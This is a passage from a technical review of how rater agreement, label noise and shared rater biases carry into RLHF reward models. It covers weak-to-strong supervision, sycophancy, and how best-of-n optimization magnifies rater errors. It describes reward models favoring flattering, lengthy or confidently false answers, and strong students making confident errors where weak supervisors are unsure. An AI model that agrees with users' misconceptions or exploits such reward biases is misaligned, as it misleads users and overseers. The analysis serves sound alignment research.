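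AI raters tend to agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of pairs and AI raters on over 90%. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges gave the same verdict on 82% of comparisons, and two people did so on 44%. Most of that gap came from ties, since the AI judges gave opposite verdicts on about 7% of comparisons and the people on 10%.

High agreement could mean that AI raters are accurate or that they make the same mistakes, and distinguishing the two requires comparing their judgments with a criterion. Two raters who agree on 90% of pairs might each be right about 95% of the time and err independently, or they might each be right only 80% of the time and make three quarters of their errors on the same pairs.

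The study of personalized answers comes close to having one, because users are the authority on which answer they would rather receive. An AI judge and a family of existing reward models all chose the personalized answer substantially more often than the users did. This is direct evidence of a shared bias in AI raters, though one study can't show how common such biases are. On pairs where the user had a strong preference, the judge picked the user's choice 59.6% of the time and the reward models averaged 58.8%.

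### Reading a model's agreement with its raters

A model that avoids the experts' random slips can agree with their labels more often than the experts agree with one another. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* nevertheless describes the experts' 71.4% agreement as a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on their labels. The same arithmetic that turned 68% agreement between two raters into 80% agreement with a model would put the limit at about 83%. The paper's own model matched 65.7% of the labels on new pairs.

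That calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If the experts instead always agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, no model could match more than 71.4% of an individual expert's labels, because it could only guess on the evenly split pairs. The true ceiling must therefore be between 71.4%, the rate at which the experts agree with one another, and 83%.

The figures from Stiennon and colleagues suggest that the ceiling is often nearer the top of such a range. Gooding and Mansoor report that using the majority of three labelers raised agreement from 72% to 77%. If the second figure compares one labeler with the majority of three others, it would be 78% when all pairs are equally hard, and still 72% when some pairs are clear and the rest evenly split.

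A model can reach this ceiling without being accurate. In the table below, raters follow a shared rule on 80% of pairs and slip on the rest, and the model follows the same rule without slipping:

| Pairs where the shared rule is right | Two raters agree | Model agrees with a rater | Rater is correct | Model is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 70% | 68% | 80% | 62% | 70% |
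| 40% | 68% | 80% | 44% | 40% |

The agreement figures are the same in every row, even though the model is perfect in the first and worse than its raters in the last. Agreement above the human level is therefore evidence that the model has removed noise, but not that it is accurate.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allows a rare comparison between a reward model's accuracy and the raters' own consistency. The model, trained on other participants' choices, predicted a new participant's strong preferences 72.8% of the time. Participants repeated 73.9% of their own strong preferences after three days. The model therefore predicted people's choices about as well as their own earlier choices did, without having seen any of those people's choices. The comparison is rough because only 46 of the repeated pairs began with a strong preference, and participants could switch to a tie while the model couldn't.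 If the 73.9% is right and participants slip equally often on all pairs, a model could reach about 85% accuracy, so this one may be missing part of what people want.

Reward models also learn less from comparisons on which raters disagree. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons of summaries, then checked their scores against expert ratings of other summaries. The model trained on the comparisons raters disagreed about most had a rank correlation of .09 with the experts' ratings of relevance. The model trained on a mix of comparisons, some with disagreement and some with agreement, reached .74.

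### Tests for replacing a rater

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every item. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement among the three labels before and after the replacement. A model passes if replacing a person doesn't increase disagreement by more than about 10%, after allowing for sampling error.

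Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. In 49 of those, the panel with the model agreed more than the all-human panel, so the model agreed with people more than they agreed with one another. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, Krippendorff's alpha was .28 for the all-human panels and .33 for the panels with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each mixed panel contains one pair of people and two pairs of a person and the model, so Gemini's agreement with a typical person must have been about .36. For a model that matched the raters' consensus perfectly, that figure would be roughly √.28, or .53. Gemini was therefore closer to the consensus than a typical rater, but well short of matching it.

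Results depended heavily on the task. On a dataset about persuasion, the same model cut agreement from .31 to .06, and none of the models passed. For political texts, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found that recent language models agreed with trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, and more often than crowd workers did. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the coders.

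Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with people. When they simulated a shared bias, models noisier than the human raters still passed less than 5% of the time. This shows that the test still screens out noisy models when everyone is biased, but it would not screen out a consistent model with the same bias. Suppose that, for each pair in some set, 60% of raters wrongly prefer the longer answer. Two raters agree on 52% of these pairs, while a model that always picks the longer answer agrees with each rater on 60%. Replacing a rater with the model would raise agreement, even though the rater is right on 40% of the pairs and the model is right on none.

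Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method on one of their datasets, a collection of small photographs with known correct labels. People labeled 94% of the photographs correctly on average. Of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the other 36 did. Passing was a good sign of accuracy on this dataset, presumably because most people are nearly always right about what a photograph shows. We can infer little from this result about tasks where most people make the same mistake.

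### Disagreement as a difference in values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most disagreement between raters reflects what different people want, whereas this report has so far treated it as noise for a model to remove. They studied two datasets with several labels for each pair of chatbot answers, and found that raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. After reading samples of these pairs, they attributed over 75% of the disagreements to matters such as length, level of detail or a vague prompt. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers are 356 and 53 words long.

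If such disagreements are a matter of taste, a reward model that picks the majority's choice isn't correcting errors. Suppose 60% of users prefer the short answer about necklaces. A model that always picks it agrees with 60% of users, while two randomly chosen users agree 52% of the time. The model looks better than a single rater, but it gives the other 40% of users the answer they like less.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models score pairs of answers that divided raters much like pairs on which raters agreed, even when the training data include every rater's label. A model could instead reflect the split by giving the two answers similar scores. Skywork, a large public reward model, gave the answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of being preferred when raters agreed on a preference, and 76% when most raters had called the pair a tie.

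Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, seem to have found the opposite. When their reward model gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, people chose it roughly 70% of the time. But a model can be right on average and still be unable to tell which pairs divide raters. A model whose favorite wins 72% of the time overall would be perfectly calibrated if it predicted 72% for every pair, even if raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on others. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, and these were noticeably better at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on.

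Ghafouri and colleagues answer such arguments by saying that a label may not express a preference at all. If a dissenting rater would answer differently next week, the dissent isn't a value that a model ought to represent. In the retest of personalized answers, people failed to repeat 32% of their choices, while different labelers in the data from Stiennon and colleagues disagreed on only 28% of comparisons. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but occasion noise alone could produce as much disagreement as raters usually show.

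Zhang and colleagues' reasons for the disagreements are also uncertain, because they inferred them from the answers without asking the raters again. A careless rater who picked the 356-word answer at random would look like someone who prefers detail. Some disagreements also disappear with more care. When the researchers on Stiennon's team discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, although some may have just given way to colleagues. Nakamura and colleagues found that clearer instructions increased agreement among coders, so part of the original disagreement was about what the instructions meant.

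Noise doesn't explain all the disagreement between raters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again. No repeat differed from the first rating by more than one point, but raters' agreement with each other on similarity of meaning was only .33 (Krippendorff's alpha). They may have had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

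Raters can also differ consistently by social group. Omar and colleagues tested models on safety ratings of chatbot conversations, using raters from 13 overlapping demographic groups. Four models passed when the test used all the raters, but three of them failed when it used only Latinx raters. Training a reward model on the pooled labels could hide the same kind of difference.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that measuring occasion noise by repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labeling project would add $250 to the cost. If several people rated the repeated items, developers could also estimate how much of the disagreement between raters would remain after removing each rater's own noise.

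## Experiments that control the errors in the training labels

In ordinary preference data, nobody can tell which disagreements are mistakes. Some experimenters therefore add known errors to the training labels, train a reward model on them, and test it on unaltered labels. Others have a weak AI model label the training pairs, then count its mistakes by comparing its labels with human ones.

### Random labels and shifted labels

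Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a set of human comparisons in which raters also marked how much better one answer was. The labels run from −3 to +3, with 0 for a tie. In one condition, they replaced some of the labels with random draws from the seven levels. In another, which they call "systematic shift", they moved labels by one level. They then measured average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models:

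| Share of labels changed | Random labels | Labels shifted by one level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

Performance fell by less than nine points when half the labels were random, partly because a random label is often right by luck. For a pair with a real preference, three of the seven levels a random label can take reverse the preference, and one makes it a tie. With half the labels random, about 21% of all labels point the wrong way and 71% point the right way. Correct labels outnumber reversed ones unless every label is random, so the randomness mainly reduces how much information the labels carry. By the rule given earlier for flipped labels, the 8,677 training comparisons with half their labels random carry as much information as roughly 2,200 clean ones.

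Small differences in the table mean little. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the model scored 73% with three quarters of the labels shifted and 88% with all of them shifted, even though more of the same error shouldn't raise the score.

The "systematic shift" moved each label up or down by one point with equal probability, so it wasn't systematic. It could create or remove a tie, because a label of +1 became 0 or +2 and a label of 0 became +1 or −1, but it couldn't reverse a preference. When every label was shifted, almost all of them were wrong about the strength of the preference, yet the model predicted clean validation labels about as well as before because the upward and downward shifts canceled out.

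Even a rater who always overstated the strength of a preference would leave the order of the answers intact. But if raters shared an error that moved every label one level toward the longer answer, ties would become preferences for the longer answer, and slight preferences for the shorter answer would become ties. The model would learn to favor longer answers, even though no preference had been reversed. Afsharrad and colleagues didn't test this kind of shared error.

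The random labels resemble a rater's lapses of attention, so this experiment comes close to isolating the effect of removing occasion noise. Pretraining also contributes, because it lets the model learn from so few labels. But when all the labels were random, accuracy fell almost to chance, so the pretrained knowledge was almost useless without labels to show which answers people prefer. The experiment can't show that a reward model became more accurate than its labels, because RewardBench and HelpSteer2 contain different pairs.

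In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) flipped training labels in three datasets and compared ordinary training with 16 methods for handling noisy labels. Ordinary training had the highest squared error on all three. Their method compares each label with the model's predictions for similar texts and leaves out the labels that fit worst. On HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, the model trained with their method explained 31% of the variance in the clean test labels, compared with 9% for the ordinary model.

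This improvement comes partly from the models' inputs, which were the frozen internal features of an existing reward model and so already contained information about human preferences from elsewhere. The method works best when developers leave out about as many labels as are wrong, but outside an experiment they seldom know that number.

Pan and colleagues warn that the method may fail when errors are consistent. If most raters prefer the longer of two similar answers, a label that correctly favors the shorter one differs from the labels on similar comparisons. The method would then discard the few correct labels and keep the mistaken ones.

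### A teacher with a fixed bias

In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an artificial task with a bias of known size. Each answer is a list of 20 numbers, and its true quality is a weighted sum of them. The teacher compares answers using slightly wrong weights, which differ from the true ones by a fixed direction multiplied by μ, the size of the bias. It makes no random errors, so all its mistakes come from the wrong weights. The student is also a weighted sum, with weights learned from 5,000 of the teacher's comparisons, 50 noisy comparisons made with the true weights, or both.

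Here, a student with only the teacher's labels cannot improve on the teacher in any of the four ways. The teacher has no occasion noise to remove, there is no second teacher to average with, and the student gets the same cues and has no prior information. Suppose the bias is as large as the true weights and perpendicular to them. The teacher's weights then point 45 degrees away from the true ones, and if the 20 numbers follow a bell curve, the teacher puts a quarter of pairs in the wrong order. The student can represent the teacher's weights exactly, so more labels only bring it closer to the same 75% accuracy.

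Biased labels can still be useful. When μ was 0.4 or less, students that learned from the teacher's 5,000 labels did better than students that learned only from the 50 unbiased ones, because 50 noisy labels leave a lot to chance. Frankel and colleagues derive how much of the teacher's bias a training method should remove when teacher labels are plentiful:

share to remove = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the bias that the teacher's labels introduce into a training step. S/n is the random variation that comes from having only n trusted labels. If B² is 0.02 and S is 1, the best share of the bias to remove with 50 trusted labels is one half, because removing more would increase the random error by more than it reduced the error from bias. With 500 trusted labels, the best share rises to 91%.

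Frankel and colleagues then used human preference data. They trained only the final scoring layer of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, on human labels for 5% of the pairs and labels from a smaller reward model for the rest. Unlike random flips, the smaller models' disagreements with people clustered around matters of style, such as verbosity and formatting. Accuracy here means agreement with held-out preference labels:

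| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, human labels only | Student, both kinds pooled | Student, with bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Students that simply pooled the labels were less accurate than all three trained teachers. Labels from GPT-2-large had a slightly negative net effect, though a two-point difference is too small to rely on. The corrected student was more accurate than two of the trained teachers, but it also learned from human labels, so this result doesn't show a model exceeding its only rater. In the last row, the teacher is right half the time, so its labels carry no information about preferences, yet they appear to have improved the corrected student by five points. Either the correction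 helps for some unrelated reason or chance differences of that size are common.

### How much a strong student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed the human labels from the student's training altogether. They worked at OpenAI with a series of models built like GPT-4, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. For the reward-modeling test, they trained a small model on human comparisons of ChatGPT answers and had it label new pairs. A larger model then learned from those labels alone. As a ceiling, they trained the same larger model on human labels. They report the share of the performance gap recovered:

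share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher matches 60% of human labels, the ceiling model 75% and the student 61.5%, the student has recovered a tenth of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. In reward modeling, students usually recovered around 10% and almost never more than 20%, even when they were only a little larger than their teachers. On 22 standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, the largest students often recovered more than half.

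Random errors in the human test labels can't explain the low share, because they shrink both differences in the formula in the same proportion.

The teacher's labels contain no occasion noise, because the teacher model gives the same pair the same probability every time. Its retest reliability is therefore 1, and the retest ceiling leaves no room for gain from judgmental bootstrapping in the strict sense. Pooling is also ruled out, because there is only one teacher. The gain must therefore come from fuller use of the text, from knowledge the student gained in pretraining, or from the student's failure to learn some of the teacher's repeated errors. A regression does something similar to the last of these when it drops a clinician's repeatable quirks. The basic experiment can't distinguish between these three sources.

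Another result suggests that the student benefits from knowing the material. Before training on the weak labels, Burns and colleagues had the student practice predicting the text of the answers in the dataset, without seeing which ones people preferred. This raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model got the same practice. Some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned a little about what good answers look like.

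### Learning the teacher's mistakes

When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on human labels often rose early in training and then fell, well before it had seen every training pair once. The student was learning patterns in the teacher's mistakes that carried over to new pairs, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model memorizes examples it has seen repeatedly. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling, but Burns and colleagues could find that moment only by checking against the human labels. The theorems on early stopping have the same limitation.

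The student's agreement with the teacher also shows that it copied some of the teacher's errors. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of pairs. A perfect student would agree with it on those 70%, and a student whose errors were unrelated to the teacher's would agree less often. Agreement above 70% therefore means that the two make some of the same mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, in reward modeling as well as in the other tasks.

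Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. When the researchers varied the type of mistake, students outperformed their teachers by more if the mistakes were harder to imitate.

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) show mathematically which of its teachers' errors a student learns. As in the earlier example of the padded answer, a student that fits a weighted sum of fixed features inherits the errors it can represent and, with plenty of data, drops the rest. Two equally accurate sets of teachers can therefore produce students that differ greatly in accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 6 when most of the teachers' error lies in features the student has and 3 when most of it lies elsewhere.

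By this account, a preference for length is about the worst kind of error a rater can have. Any language model can represent the length of an answer, so a reward model learns the error in full. An error that depends on something outside the text, such as the order in which a rater read the answers, would mostly average out if the order was random.

The theory seems to predict that larger students should inherit more of the errors in their labels, because they can represent more, but Burns and colleagues found the opposite. The theory and the finding are compatible if, in practice, inheritance depends on how easily a student learns an error from limited data. A larger student may already have a good representation of the right answer and learn it before the errors. Li and Cai's results don't cover this case, because they exclude fully retraining a neural network.

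As with human raters, the teachers' labels alone can't show whether a student has improved on its teacher. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the same labels are consistent with two possible truths. Under one, the student's squared error is 1 higher than the teacher's, and under the other it is 3 lower. Clean labels can distinguish the two cases, and few may be needed, because choosing among m teachers requires determining at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student uses.

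### Confident errors where the teacher is unsure

A student can also make mistakes of its own. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, prove that

student's error ≤ (√teacher's error + √misfit)²

where misfit, as before, is the average squared difference between student and teacher. In the theorem by Charikar and colleagues, misfit counts in the student's favor, and here it counts against. Suppose the teacher's error is 4 and the misfit is 1. Charikar and colleagues' assumptions guarantee that the student's error is at most 3. Without those assumptions it could be anywhere from 1 to 9, because the student may have moved away from the truth instead of toward it.

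Osooli and colleagues trained a weak and a strong Llama model in four ways, each on two datasets of safety preferences. They looked for pairs of answers on which the strong model was confidently wrong, giving the preferred answer less than a 25% chance, while the weak model was unsure, giving it between 25% and 75%. They call this "blind-spot deception", though it requires no intent to deceive. Such pairs made up between 0.2% and 46% of the strong model's errors.

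Across the eight combinations, this share rose with the variance of the strong model's confidence (a rank correlation of .93). "Variance" here means how much confidence differs from one pair to another, not how inconsistent a rater is. Part of the correlation follows from the definitions, because a model can only make confident mistakes if it makes confident predictions. The model with nearly the lowest variance had a standard deviation of about 0.12, so if its confidence centered on 50%, it could hardly ever fall below 25%.

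On one dataset, the strong model with the most variable confidence had fewer of these errors than another strong model (7% against 16%), so variability in confidence alone doesn't determine them. Osooli and colleagues call their correlations exploratory. They also measured the confidence of the models that write answers, not of the reward models. Training the answer-writing models adds its own errors, so the experiment doesn't separate the reward model's contribution from the effects of later steps.

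### When the dataset changes

A student could beat its teacher by learning the peculiarities of one dataset. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They paired a Llama teacher with 1 billion parameters with a Llama student with 8 billion, and used a similar pair from the Qwen family. Three of their datasets were about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each student learned from weak labels on one dataset, then judged pairs of answers from that dataset and from the other two of its kind. The prompts, the style of the answers and the labeling rules all changed between datasets, but no student trained on helpfulness was tested on harmlessness, or the reverse.

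With ordinary training, students in Le and colleagues' experiments beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on a new dataset, tied in one and lost by 0.04 percentage points in the other. The average gain was 2.4 points on new datasets and 1.2 points on the original ones. These results support a milder reading than Le and colleagues' conclusion that gains on the original dataset can hide failures elsewhere. Still, some gains almost vanished on new datasets. A Llama student that learned from one set of harmlessness labels gained 3.1 points on that set but nothing on one of the others.

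The distance from the ceiling did grow, from 1.0 point on the original datasets to 6.4 points on new ones. Only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points came from the weak labels. The rest remained when the strong model learned from the original dataset's own labels, so a perfect teacher wouldn't have prevented most of the loss. Developers who train a reward model on one kind of request and use it on another can expect this loss whoever does the rating.

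The study also shows that the share of the gap recovered can mislead when the gap is small. One Qwen student scored just 0.8 points higher than its teacher but "recovered" about 1,000% of the gap, because the teacher was already within a tenth of a point of the ceiling.

Le and colleagues improved the students by penalizing them when their internal features moved far from their pretrained state. This raised the average gain to 2.3 points on the original datasets and 3.4 on new ones. The result is some evidence for the pretraining route, because students did better when they kept more of what they had learned in pretraining. But the penalty also makes a student copy its teacher less closely, so it may have worked partly by keeping the student from learning the teacher's errors. Stopping training early, which also limits copying, gave some of the same benefit in the one setting where they compared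 the two methods.

### Weak AI teachers as stand-ins for people

Burns and colleagues used the weak model to stand in for a person supervising a more capable AI system. They point out that weak models and people may make different kinds of mistakes. A small language model errs because it lacks ability, and a large model has had little reason to learn how small models go wrong. But large models train on huge amounts of human writing and can predict what people will think and say, including their mistakes. A student may therefore copy a human rater's errors more easily than a weak model's. Students gain less when errors are easy to copy, so experiments with AI teachers probably overstate how well a reward model can avoid the errors that human raters share.

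The student's pretraining may also have made the task too easy. The text it learned from contains human discussions of the test questions, so the weak labels only had to bring out knowledge that people had already written down. Burns and colleagues expect that knowledge no one has expressed would be harder to bring out.

In another respect, these experiments understate what a reward model could gain, because a fixed AI teacher's labels have none of the occasion noise that judgmental bootstrapping can remove from human labels. The experiments with random labels simulate this noise, but they spread the errors evenly over all pairs, while people make more errors on hard pairs.

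Burns and colleagues suggest checking the comparison by having third-graders label data for the strongest models. The labels would then contain human mistakes, but adults would still know the right answers. In their reward-modeling test and in most of the others, the answer key consists of human preferences. If people wrongly favor long answers, a student that learns to do the same moves closer to the ceiling, and this is counted as a success.

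## Rater errors found in reward models and enlarged by optimization

Researchers can tell a shared error from a shared taste only if they know which answer in a pair is worse, so they often make pairs by adding a flaw to a good answer. Most of the errors they have found lower G, the match between the raters' rule and the best rule, because raters give the wrong weight to something they can see. Other errors arise because the answer doesn't contain the facts needed to judge it, which limits Re.

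### Length and polish

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions in twelve ways. Some answers were correct, while others contained invented facts, spelling mistakes or broken grammar. Each kind came in a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. (One answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day for stress.) They then had 377 crowd workers compare the answers, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players:

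| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

The gap between the ratings of two kinds of answer predicts how often one is chosen over the other. Crowd workers would choose a long correct answer over a long one with major errors only about 59% of the time. They would choose the long answer with major errors over a short correct one about 58% of the time, so following their shared rule gives the wrong answer for such pairs. GPT-4 and the experts, who were well-educated English speakers but not subject specialists, would choose the short correct answer. But GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones.

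Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for similar errors in reward models. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, lists, jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as constant as possible. Four reward models trained on the same public preference data scored both versions, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models favored the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and the longer version in 60.1%. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority of the three people on more than half of the pairs. Averaged over the five features tested, the amount of the feature correlated −.12 with people's choices and +.36 with the models'.

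A weak tendency in the training labels could have produced a strong one in the models. When only one of two answers in the training data used jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that had no other way to tell two answers apart would favor the one with jargon every time. It would follow the raters' tendency more consistently than they did, which helps when the tendency is sound but here would exaggerate a bias.

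The comparison probably overstates the difference, though. Different people labeled the training data and judged the rewritten answers, and some of the rewrites were extreme. One changes a remark about healthy blood pressure into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". People may well reject that but accept the jargon in a competent answer.

Some of a reward model's preference for length may not come from its raters. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on human comparisons after swapping some of the labels. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was .16 with the original labels and .39 with half of them swapped, although the two figures may be different kinds of correlation. When half the labels are swapped, they carry no information, so the preference for length must have come from the model or the training procedure. A reward model trained on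 noisy labels can therefore make a consistent error that its raters never made.

### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers, who didn't see these instructions, marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. The crowd workers missed more errors when the answer sounded confident.

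The crowd workers also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than the models' ordinary answers. By the researchers' count, the cautious answers contained fewer, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Weighting a cue in the wrong direction usually lowers G far more than giving it too much weight.

Favoring answers in complex language is less clearly a mistake. In the same study, such answers contained fewer factual errors, so a rater who trusted them more would often have been right. As with length, G depends on the answers as well as on the rater.

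Ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of .68 with ratings of overall quality, but this doesn't show that confidence caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues also didn't test a reward model. They found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters considered equally good. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways. There is therefore a strong case that a confident tone misleads raters, but the argument that reward models learn this error from them depends mostly on the findings about jargon.

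### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowd workers' preferences, in terms of 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

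Agreeing with the user is often correct, so this finding alone doesn't establish an error. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to record how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers to their own questions, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. This preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

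When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was more agreeable than the rejected one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests as a possible reason that people who judge answers to their own prompts will favor those that repeat their misconceptions, which an independent rater may not share. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions.

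Reward models have learned some of this error. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's reward model, which had learned from both human and AI judgments, on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the false answer 45% of the time. The difference suggests that much of the 95% reflected a preference for fuller answers. The false answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers who judged the same kind of pairs also did worse as the misconceptions got harder.

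Reward models don't seem to rely on agreement more than people do. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more flattering version about half the time, and reward models favored it at a similar or slightly lower rate. General-purpose language models used as judges favored it 75% to 85% of the time. Shapira and colleagues used reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake. The correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, and the agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%.

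### Claims the rater cannot check

If raters miss a false claim about a drug's dosage, their G falls, because a well-informed reader could have spotted the error from the text. If an answer describes a story that neither the rater nor the reward model has read, Re limits their accuracy instead.

In Wu and Aji's study, crowd workers hardly noticed small factual errors. Judging by their ratings, they would choose a correct answer over one with a single minor error 52% of the time. GPT-4 would do so 60% of the time, presumably because it had learned many of the relevant facts in pretraining. A model has the best chance of improving on its raters with errors of this kind.

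Knowing more than a crowd worker is still a low standard. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had people add false information and misrepresentations of Korean culture to answers. They found that reward models and AI judges failed to penalize these errors properly. Neither study compared a reward model with the people whose labels trained it, so neither shows how much of the weakness came from the raters.

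### Strain that many raters share

Occasion noise can turn into shared error if the same circumstances affect many raters at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the strain of reading about violence or self-harm for weeks, under time pressure and with little support, may lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. Retesting a rater under the same conditions wouldn't reveal the change.

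In their model, a fraction f of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing one kind of answer by δ. The share of labels favoring that answer rises by f × δ, however many raters there are. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which corresponds to a gap of 0.12 between the reward model's scores for the two kinds of answer.

Training can enlarge this small gap. During reinforcement learning, developers usually penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by exp(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With a λ of 0.1, a policy that originally gave the two answers equally often would give the comforting one 77% of the time.

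All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but report no results. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators. It isn't known how often preference raters work under similar conditions, or whether their choices change when they do. Testing the most direct prediction, that raters' preference for validating answers grows with exposure, requires companies' private records. Outsiders can test whether a chatbot becomes unusually comforting only when users are distressed, but its developers may have intended that behavior.

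### How optimization enlarges an error

Suppose that a policy puts a confident false claim in 10% of its answers, and that raters share a rule that places any such answer above any sound one. On all other pairs the rule is right. Each rater follows the rule 80% of the time, and the reward model always does. The developers have the policy write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Someone then compares this answer with one more ordinary answer from the same policy:

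| Answers written (n) | Selected answer has a false claim | Pairs where the rule is wrong | Rater is correct | Reward model is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 69% | 82% |
| 4 | 34% | 38% | 57% | 62% |
| 8 | 57% | 56% | 47% | 44% |
| 16 | 81% | 75% | 35% | 25% |

The selected answer is sound only if all n answers are, which has probability 0.9^n. The rule is wrong whenever exactly one of the two answers in the comparison has a false claim. Once n reaches seven, this happens in more than half of the pairs, so the reward model's advantage over a rater, (1 − q) × (1 − 2t), turns negative. This reversal comes from the change in the answers, since the raters and the reward model are the same in every row.

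Real reward models seldom rank every flawed answer above every sound one, but optimizing against them can still make errors more common. Shapira and colleagues prove that best-of-n selection multiplies an answer's probability by n × U^(n−1), where U is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher. With 16 answers, the best-scoring answer becomes 16 times as likely and one at the 90th percentile about three times as likely, while an average one is almost never selected. As n grows, an error's frequency therefore depends more on whether it appears among the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward model penalizes it on average.

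A developer who tests a reward model with only two candidates may conclude that it reduces flawed answers, even if it increases them when there are more candidates. Suppose again that 10% of answers are flawed, and that the reward model gives the lowest scores to four fifths of these and the highest scores to the remaining fifth, with all the sound answers in between. With two candidates, the share of flawed answers among those selected falls from 10% to about 5%. With 16 candidates it is 28%, and with 64 it is 73%.

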